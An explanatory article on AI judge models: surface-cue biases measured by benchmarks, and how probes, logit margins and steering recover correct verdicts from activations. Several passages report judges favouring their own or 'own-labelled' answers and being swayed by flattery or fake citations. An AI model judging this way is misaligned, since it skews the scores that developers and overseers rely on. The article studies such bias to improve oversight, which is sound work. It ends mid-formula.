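# Using internal correctness signals when an AI judge's stated verdict is biased

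## AI judges, their biases, and how a model's activations are read

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of other models. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions, and it returns a verdict, which may be a preferred answer, a score, or a yes or no. Grading by people is slow and expensive, so developers now use judges for much of it, including testing new models, ranking competing systems and labeling training examples for later models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's biases may pass to models trained on its labels.

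An AI judge's verdict is easy to sway. The judge may pick an answer because it is longer, comes first or was supposedly written by a famous model. Such features are called surface cues, meaning that they affect the verdict but have no bearing on the answer's quality. The judge computes many intermediate numbers before it states a verdict, and anyone who runs the model can read them. When the verdict is wrong, these numbers sometimes still encode the right judgment, and an overseer could then rely on them instead. In other cases they encode the same mistake as the verdict.

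An AI judge's biases depend heavily on the judging format. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to one question and chooses the better. In single-answer scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a mark, or simply accepts or rejects it. The order of answers can only bias the judge when there are two. Order-averaging removes that bias by having the judge assess the pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments. Accept-or-reject judges can be biased by the examples in their prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the worked examples ended in "Yes", the judge accepted so many more answers that measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were unchanged. An equal skew towards "No" had no matching effect. The same model can also look biased in one format and fair in another. In *The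 Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Claude Opus 5 favoured itself by 0.97 places when ranking answers but showed a bias of only 0.02 when scoring them.

### How far surface cues move verdicts

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge biased only when its verdict shifts systematically while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A judge that overlooks an arithmetic slip has made an error, but that alone is not a bias. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertive wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. Two come from the context, namely a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a "wait, let me think" inserted between the answers so that the second looks like a correction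 of the first. The other three are position, gender and race.

To build the tests, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the seven surface biases a language model rewrote each pair, adding the cue to the worse answer and stripping it from the better one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs again, and only those on which it still agreed with the human label stayed in. That filter is itself an AI judge. Pairs whose cue fooled Gemini dropped out along with pairs that the rewriting had spoiled, so the published rates may be somewhat low. The measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

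BSR = (verdicts right before the cue and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the cue)

The table gives it in percent for six general-purpose judges.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Formatting | Claimed majority | Position | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
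| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

Training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee that it will resist the cues better. The cues overturned 42.4% of the correct verdicts of Prometheus-7B, which was fine-tuned for judging. Judges with similar accuracy on clean data can also differ in how often cues change their verdicts. Two reward models (judges that output a single number, mostly for use in training) scored 83.1% and 83.0% without cues, but the cues overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

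All of these judges are now old. The best figures for newer ones come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which reports pairwise tests run in October 2026. Judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted those chance changes. The figures give the number of verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance and in either direction, and are not directly comparable with the rates above.

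| Judge | Position | Claimed majority | Padding on the better answer | Emotional tone | Fake citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 | 19 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 13 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 35 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 35 | 26 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 14 |
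| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 15 | 7 | 17 | 7 |

The 2026 judges show almost none of the old preference for one position. Their remaining bias is mostly a tendency to penalize answers that carry a cue, such as a fake citation. Adding a fake citation to the better answer cut their median accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding it to the worse answer raised accuracy to 89%. A test that puts the cue only on the worse answer would therefore make this bias look like skill. Some of the penalty may be justified, because the citations were invented and some were implausible (one credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest), and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers somewhat less clear.

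How much length bias an AI judge appears to have depends heavily on how it is measured. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, expanded answers to nearly three times their length in a way that should lead a fair judge to call a tie. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also in the first audit, preferred the longer version by 0.44 and 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways besides length, so a correlation across them can miss a preference that controlled pairs reveal. Soumik also found that four of five judges strongly favoured answers with markdown formatting over the same content in plain prose, whereas two human annotators chose the markdown version only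 57% of the time.

Repeating a test does not reveal these problems. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but still heavily favored one position.

Researchers disagree more about self-preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers by 7.6 points and GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3, after adjusting for the preferences of humans and six unrelated judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten judges score selections of story elements, which carry no writing style. When the judges weren't told who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that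 gave nearly everything the same marks. But selections labelled "your own selection" still scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them.

Access to evidence does not always help either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with tools that inspected a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. A false note from an "expert" had told it to expect failure, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. The transcript contains both the correct finding and the wrong verdict. Most judges write down much less, so we have to look for the correct finding inside the model.

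### Reading and editing activations

A language model splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are its activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A researcher picks one layer and one token, often the last before the verdict, and calls that list h. A layer nearer the middle is often better to read than the final layer, because the final layer mainly serves to choose the next token.

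A linear probe turns h into a probability, for example that an answer is correct:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.1, the products would be 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, the total with b would be 1.0, and p would be about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for items labeled "correct" and close to 0 for the others. It doesn't change the judge's own weights. A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred items, so only its accuracy on items outside the training set counts. As a further check, researchers train a second probe on shuffled labels.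 This probe should do no better than guessing on items outside the training set.

This research began with factual questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without any labels. They paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two versions confident probabilities adding up to one. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Some of that modest lead may come from the scoring, which took the better of the two ways to read the direction. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's stated accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell then trained a small neural network on the activations for true and false statements. On topics absent from its training,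 it classified 71% to 83% correctly, depending on the model, while asking a model directly, with a few examples, never exceeded 56%. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. A model can thus encode the right answer and keep stating a wrong one, though such probes often fail on new kinds of question. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied judges and found that when a verdict is wrong, a probe can likewise recover a preference that the verdict doesn't show.

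A fair comparison also has to get the most out of the judge's output. Before it prints a word, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. For a yes-or-no judge the logit margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

and the verdict is YES whenever m is above zero. Zero need not be the best cut-off. Burns and colleagues moved it to the point where half the answers came out positive, and gained about five points of accuracy on average. A probe that beats the printed verdict but not this repair has added little. The size of the internal-output gap, the difference between how well activations and verdict predict the right judgment, therefore depends on how carefully one reads the output.

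AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Suppose a judge checks five answers. The three correct ones get margins of 4.1, 3.2 and 1.5, and the two incorrect ones get 2.0 and 0.6. Every margin is above zero, so the judge says YES five times and is right three times. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher margin in all but one (1.5 against 2.0), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A cut-off at 1.0 would give four right verdicts out of five, but finding it requires some labelled answers or a good guess at how many are correct.

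Probes only read. Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

The direction v is a list of numbers as long as h, and a sets how far to move h along v; a negative a moves h the opposite way. A common choice for v is the average activation on correct answers minus the average on incorrect ones. Ablation, a related edit, removes the part of h that lies along v. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run a judge on a pair of answers, store its layer 18 activations, swap the answers, and run it again with the stored activations in place of the new ones at that layer. If the second run then gives the first run's verdict, the activations at that layer were enough to determine it.

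### What a reading can prove

Mukherjee and Sitaram keep apart three claims that are easy to run together:

- The right judgment is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations.
- Editing the activations changes the verdict.
- The judge used this information when it reached its verdict.

Decoding a signal from a judge's activations doesn't show that the signal can influence the verdict, and changing the verdict by editing the signal doesn't show that the judge normally uses it. A probe could probably tell from the activations whether an answer is in French, even if the judge's verdicts never depend on the language. A strong edit may flip a verdict by pushing the activations to values they never take in normal use, which is little evidence of how the judge decides without the edit. In 39 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the layer at which patching first flipped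 the verdict with how much a probe improved on the verdict, and found practically no relation (a correlation of 0.06). They claim decodability and causal influence but leave actual use open. An overseer who only wants to replace the verdict with a probe's reading needs only evidence of decodability. Repairing a judge by steering also requires evidence from edits, and explaining why the judge went wrong requires evidence of use, which is the hardest to get.

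A probe's results can mislead because what it measures depends on its training labels. Suppose the training set contains only items that a yes-or-no judge got right. The labels "this answer is correct" and "the judge will say YES" are then identical on every item, so training does not favour either one, and the probe may learn to predict the verdict instead of correctness. This would go unnoticed on new items that the judge gets right, but the probe would repeat the judge's mistakes on the others. A researcher could then conclude that the activations contain the same error as the verdict, when the problem is the choice of training items.

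Including a few wrong verdicts may not be enough to stop a probe from learning the judge's verdict instead of the correct one. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a probe that copies its verdicts is also right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy can't show which one the probe learned. Accuracy on the other 10% can, because a perfect copy scores zero there. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem, because their two versions of each question differed both in truth and in whether they ended in "Yes" or "No". They subtracted each group's average activation before training to keep the probe from learning the ending. For judges, the safest labels come from human ratings or checkable answers, on a set with many wrong verdicts. A probe trained on labels from a second AI judge would learn that judge's biases.

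## A verifier that answers yes to every question

Formal logic supplies reliable labels for a probe, because a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 conclusions to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and asked whether each one followed. Half did, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from corrupted conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's own logit margin, which can be computed from the output scores without training, reached 0.887. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output scores, and was lost only when the model turned those scores into a verdict.

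The same behaviour appears on other sets of questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". On plainly worded questions, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97.0% of the invalid ones, while the much larger Gemma 4 31B judged about 98% of both kinds correctly. Bigger judges can show a milder form of this behaviour. In Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models checked feedback on students' programs, and most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Neither study measured logit margins, so their results don't show whether these judges had the same fault as Qwen3-0.6B.

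### The conclusions and the hold-out test

The arguments come from a collection generated with GPT-5 for a different purpose in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The collection has 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written on 20 topics such as weather or sports, for a total of 600 English arguments. Villuri and colleagues showed the model the premises as a numbered list, followed by a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO.

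Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a corrupted one. A language model wrote the 600 corrupted conclusions, and an independent check confirmed that each contained a single edit and no longer followed from the premises. Because text written by a language model might contain recognizable traces, the researchers made another 503 corrupted conclusions with fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too.

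| Corruption | Number | Made by | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement reversed (is / is not) | 527 | Language model | 0.985 |
| Main clause negated | 329 | Rule | 0.994 |
| "Some" strengthened to "all" | 106 | Rule | 0.975 |
| Roles swapped within a sentence | 46 | Rule | 0.917 |
| Parts swapped between two clauses | 27 | Language model | 0.864 |
| One entity replaced by another | 68 | Both | 0.76–0.81 |

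The swaps are the hardest to detect from wording because nearly all of them use exactly the same words as the true conclusion. For example, a conclusion that the application builds and the system marks the module as tested becomes a conclusion that the module builds and the system marks the application as tested. The probe's AUC was 0.897 on the 73 swaps of both kinds.

A probe trained on a logical structure might just memorize what that structure's correct conclusion looks like. Villuri and colleagues therefore trained on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and chose layer 18 all 30 times. The AUC was at least 0.90 on every held-out structure, and the probe's yes-or-no accuracy was 89.8%.

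The verdict never changed, so the probe can't have scored well by copying it. On ordinary data, a probe might still do so. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which a model's own judgment was wrong. Probes trained on correctness labels often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

Some of the 0.964 does not depend on the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed them, a probe could still tell valid from corrupted conclusions with an AUC of 0.817. The AUC was 0.828 with another argument's premises and 0.962 with the right ones. Negated conclusions were recognizable without the premises (0.933), probably because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. Plausibility can also mislead a judge, for example when an invalid syllogism has a believable conclusion. Role swaps largely remove this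 clue. On those, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the activations reflect the argument itself, although there were only 46 such cases.

Simpler methods that used only the text did worse than the full probe. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model gave 0.642. In Qwen3-0.6B, the signal was weak up to layer 4 (at most 0.60) and levelled off at 0.95–0.96 by layer 16, so the model seems to compute the signal rather than just carry it over from the words.

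### A misplaced threshold

Qwen3-0.6B's margin was above zero, the threshold for YES, on every trial. Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than corrupted ones, but both groups lay far above the threshold. Villuri and colleagues express the distance as

offset = (mean of the margins) / (standard deviation of the margins)

and found an offset of +4.6, meaning that the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The six margins below are invented, but they have the same offset and nearly the same AUC (8/9, or 0.89) as the real ones.

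| Invented conclusion | Margin | Threshold 0 | Threshold 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| B, valid | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| C, corrupted | 3.2 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| D, valid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| E, corrupted | 2.6 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| F, corrupted | 1.9 | YES (wrong) | NO |

Raising the threshold corrects E and F, so five of the six verdicts are right instead of three. Raising it enough to correct C would make D wrong, because C has a higher margin than D.

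The value 2.93 is the average threshold that Villuri and colleagues fitted to the real margins. As with the probe, they fitted each threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, closing 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's verdicts and the probe's. The remaining errors come from overlap between the two groups, whose mean margins are 1.72 standard deviations apart. For two equal bell curves at that distance, the best possible threshold is right about 80.5% of the time, so a different single threshold could add little.

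The repair needs hardly any labels. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half the conclusions pass, also gave 81.0% accuracy, but this relies on knowing that half of them are valid. If 90% of the answers were correct, a threshold at the median would reject at least 40 correct answers in every hundred. Estimating the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholders gave only 55.9%. The threshold also depends on how the question is worded. A threshold set on one phrasing and applied to another gave 77–83% accuracy when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63–75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations.

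Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. On 1,120 trials measured with and without them, the offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). The examples did a little more than recentre the margins, since the order of individual conclusions also shifted somewhat (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. This method matches the probe's accuracy and needs no labelled conclusions, but it uses far more computation.

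Villuri and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models, using three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations it was no better than guessing. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a judge that always gives one answer must score 50% on a balanced set. More informatively, each model's margin AUC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy, so changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold and had little effect on the ranking.

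The other 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as B for "follows" and A for "doesn't follow". With these labels and one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model (4B) had a margin AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

The 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6 and answered YES almost every time before it received any training on human approval, so the fault began earlier. At the same stage, the 4B model was well centred, with an offset of −0.2, and was 91.4% accurate.

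*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had pointed to a similar conclusion. It compared probes with the stated answers of two earlier models on three sets of factual questions. The probes did better largely because they were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. Only one of the three sets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the stated answer was confidently wrong.

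### Three diagnoses and their remedies

When a judge's verdicts are no better than guessing, the AUCs of its margin and of a probe show which of three faults the judge has.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Move the threshold or add worked examples |
| Verdict computed but not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Use the probe's reading or edit the activations |
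| Nothing computed | Low | About as low | Use a better judge or allow more reasoning |

These faults can occur together. Qwen3-0.6B mainly had a misplaced threshold, but its probe still ranked conclusions better than its margin by 0.076, so some of the verdict never reached the output. The margin is a linear reading of the last layer, with weights fixed by how the model scores the words YES and NO. Those weights separated the two groups 75% as well as the probe's weights did, and equally well in the 4B model. "Nothing computed" is a little too strong, because a low probe AUC only means that linear probes found nothing.

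A probe should outperform the judge's logit margin, and be more accurate than the margin's verdicts at a corrected threshold, before anyone credits it with uncovering a hidden judgment. On this data, a probe that only reproduced the margin, with the threshold corrected, would have raised accuracy from 50% to 81% and appeared to have uncovered one.

A different fix is needed when the model computes a verdict but doesn't output it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. Their method, KAPPA, edits the activations until the second probe's scores agree with the first's, and this improved the models' answers. The gap it tries to close varies widely between subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correct-option probe beat the model's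 choices by 29.3 points on questions about age stereotypes, but by only 0.2 points on science and mathematics questions.

Part of the larger gap may still be a threshold problem. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the stereotype questions, which cover age and religion. The model chose it only 13–27% of the time, and the probe 38–51%. Adding a fixed bonus to that option's score might recover some of the accuracy without access to the activations.

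### Mazes the model cannot follow

A method for finding lost verdicts should also find none when a model can't do the task. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a task in which an ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two up. The candidate answer states where it ends. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't reveal whether the answer was correct. A probe given only the candidate answer scored exactly 0.500.

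Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538, and the probe reached 0.581 with 1,600 trials. Both are close to guessing, so there was almost no correctness signal to recover.

With two or three moves, the model seems to have worked out part of the answer. The margin reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, with the strongest signal at layer 18, as with the logic problems. The probe's lead of 0.118 is the largest in the study. A new threshold would help little here because the margin ranks the answers only slightly better than chance. The threshold account thus fits best where the model does the task well, while a probe helps more where the model only partly succeeds. On mazes, for example, the 1.7B model had a margin AUC of 0.799, and moving its threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

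### Larger models

On the logic problems, the probe's advantage nearly vanished in bigger versions of the same model.

| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
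| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model does worse than the 4B when it answers freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as errors. It was right in 93.7% of the other responses. Reading the margin avoids this problem, again without a probe.

The small leads at 4B and 8B are barely distinguishable from zero, with 95% intervals of about 0.001 to 0.019 and 0.000 to 0.019, respectively. They may still have practical value. The probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, and its overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%. An overseer would have to decide whether a gain of 1.8 percentage points justifies collecting labels and getting access to the model's internals.

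### When the model writes the answer itself

Much earlier work on hidden knowledge used a different design, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this by asking models to write the conclusions themselves. The probes seemed to work until the researchers compared them with ten visible features of the answers, such as length, format and completeness. On new data with keyword-based correctness labels, the features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856.

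Two strong AI judges then labelled the answers more carefully, agreeing in 99–100% of cases. With their strict labels, the features beat the 4B model's probe by 0.947 to 0.818, and adding the activations to the features brought no improvement. This is because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be seen without examining the activations. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe did.

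The apparent hidden knowledge came partly from the labels. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the careful labels counted 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer looks, so a probe that detects the same features appears to detect correctness. Length can mislead in the same way in pairwise judging, where the better answer is often the longer one. A probe that predicts correctness therefore needs to be compared with surface features of the answer, such as length, as well as with the output scores.

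In other studies, the visible text predicts correctness nearly as well as the activations do. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether long attempts at hard mathematics problems would end in the right answer. Predictions from eleven text features reached an AUC of 0.78 for a 4B model and 0.77 for an 8B model, while a probe of the hidden states reached 0.81 for both. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers reading only the text came within a few points of a detector that used internal signals, as long as the test data resembled the training data.

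When the answer is a program, scores from the model's output can work as well as a probe. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on the code model DiffuCoder had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a simple measure of the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the confidence score had the higher AUC, at 0.703 compared with 0.677 for the probe.

### Beyond synthetic logic

Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks in English, with exact labels and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They didn't test answers that people might grade differently, or the much larger models that now do a lot of the judging. They also didn't try to move the threshold by steering. Their edits to the prompt and to the output scores show that the offset controls the verdict, but not which activations produce the offset.

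In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) made a similar comparison on ordinary mathematics problems. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, then judged their own answers. The researchers compared a probe with the probability each judge gave to YES, which ranks answers in essentially the same order as the logit margin. The table gives the AUCs.

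| Judge | Problems | Judge's YES score | Probe trained on the same set | Probe trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

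Five of the six probes beat the judge's own score when the training and test problems came from the same set, by as much as 0.169. So probes can still help some models at 4B and 8B, even though their leads at those sizes were tiny on the logic problems. Size seems to matter less than how well the judge's own scores already rank the answers. Llama, whose scores ranked them worst, gained most from a probe.

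However, probes trained on one set of problems did worse than the judge's own score on the other set in five of six cases. Gulati and Wunder also changed the models' numerical precision and maximum answer length between the two sets, so the new problems may not be the only cause. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the YES score used none. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only output scores and visible features. For Llama, in the transfer from GSM8K to MATH, a classifier using seven visible features and no output scores reached an AUC of 0.771, higher than both the transferred probe and the judge.

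Two scores with similar AUCs can still differ in usefulness. If an overseer can check only 5% of the answers, the more useful score is the one with more errors in its lowest-scoring 5%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe's AUC was slightly lower than the judge's, but its lowest-scoring 5% contained 40.2% of all the errors, compared with 30.8% for the judge.

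## Judges that prefer the longer or the first answer

Moving the threshold corrected most errors made by the judge that accepted every conclusion, but it can't help a judge that scores the longer answer higher when the shorter one is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether the activations of such judges still encode the right preference. They studied 64 open-weight models, with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. Most of the results come from 50 judges of moderate size. The other models are nine reward models and five very large judges.

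Maiya, Liu and colleagues had already found, in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), that probes recover preferences more accurately than generated verdicts do in four model families. The newer study also tests what the probe has learned and when it is worth using.

### Answers built to mislead

The gap was largest on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues put together by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In the 319 adversarial pairs, the worse answer usually looks better. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of 4. The right answer is just "96". The wrong one explains the general formula in two full sentences and never gives the number. To make the set harder, Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT judges on each candidate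 pair in both orders and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Human experts had little trouble with the remaining pairs and agreed with each other on 57 of the 60 sampled.

On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the 50 judges' verdicts matched the human label less often than random guessing would, at a rate of 0.483 with the answers in one order and 0.456 after averaging over both orders. The median judge scored 0.89 on LLMBar's easier pairs. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 0.846 on the adversarial pairs.

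Order-averaging lowered accuracy, which can happen when a judge's position bias partly offsets its length bias. Suppose a judge gives 3 points to whichever answer comes first and 1 point to the longer one, and the shorter answer is better. The better answer wins 3 to 1 when it comes first and loses 4 to 0 when it comes second, so with a single random order the judge is right half the time. Averaging the scores over both orders gives the better answer 1.5 points and the longer one 2.5, so the judge is wrong every time.

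Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the output scores of the possible verdict tokens, without letting the judge write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which a judge would not have begun its reply with a verdict. Verdicts taken from the scores changed with the order of the answers on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply. Accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. Taking verdicts from the scores may therefore exaggerate position bias in the single-order verdicts, but it probably explains little of a 39-point gap.

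### Building the probe

The published recipe has seven steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled pairs using surface features only. If its accuracy on held-out pairs is below about 0.75, use the order-averaged verdict and stop.
2. Run the judge on each pair in both orders, and store its activations at every layer for the token just before the verdict.
3. At each layer, apply the model's own final weights to the activations, as if that layer were the last. This is called the logit lens, and it gives the verdict scores the model would have produced at that layer.
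4. Average these readings over the two orders.
5. Train a probe on the averaged readings and the human labels. Use four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing, in rotation, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels.
6. Take the probe's preferred answer, and use the distance of its probability from 0.5 as its confidence.
7. If the confidence is too low, pass the pair to a person.

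For a model with L layers, let m₁ to m_L be the averaged margins by which each layer favours answer A over answer B. The probe then computes

p(A is better) = sigmoid(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_L·m_L + b)

For a 40-layer judge, the lens probe has only 41 learned numbers, 40 weights and b. It reached 0.758 on adversarial LLMBar. The 0.846 figure comes from a second version, the residual-stream probe, which uses the activations themselves, compressed to the 48 directions along which they vary most. Both versions need two runs of the judge per pair, the same as order-averaging.

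The recipe uses one symbol for the cut-offs in the first and last steps, but the last step needs its own value. The confidence can never exceed 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.75 would send every pair to a person.

### Length as a rival explanation

On adversarial LLMBar, the rule "pick the shorter answer" is right 0.799 of the time. A probe trained on these labels could simply learn that rule, and would beat the lens probe if it learned it perfectly. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed nine surface features from the probe's inputs, including length, position, headings, lists and digits. For each input x they fitted the best linear prediction from the features z₁ to z₉ and kept only the remainder:

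r = x − (c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + c₉z₉)

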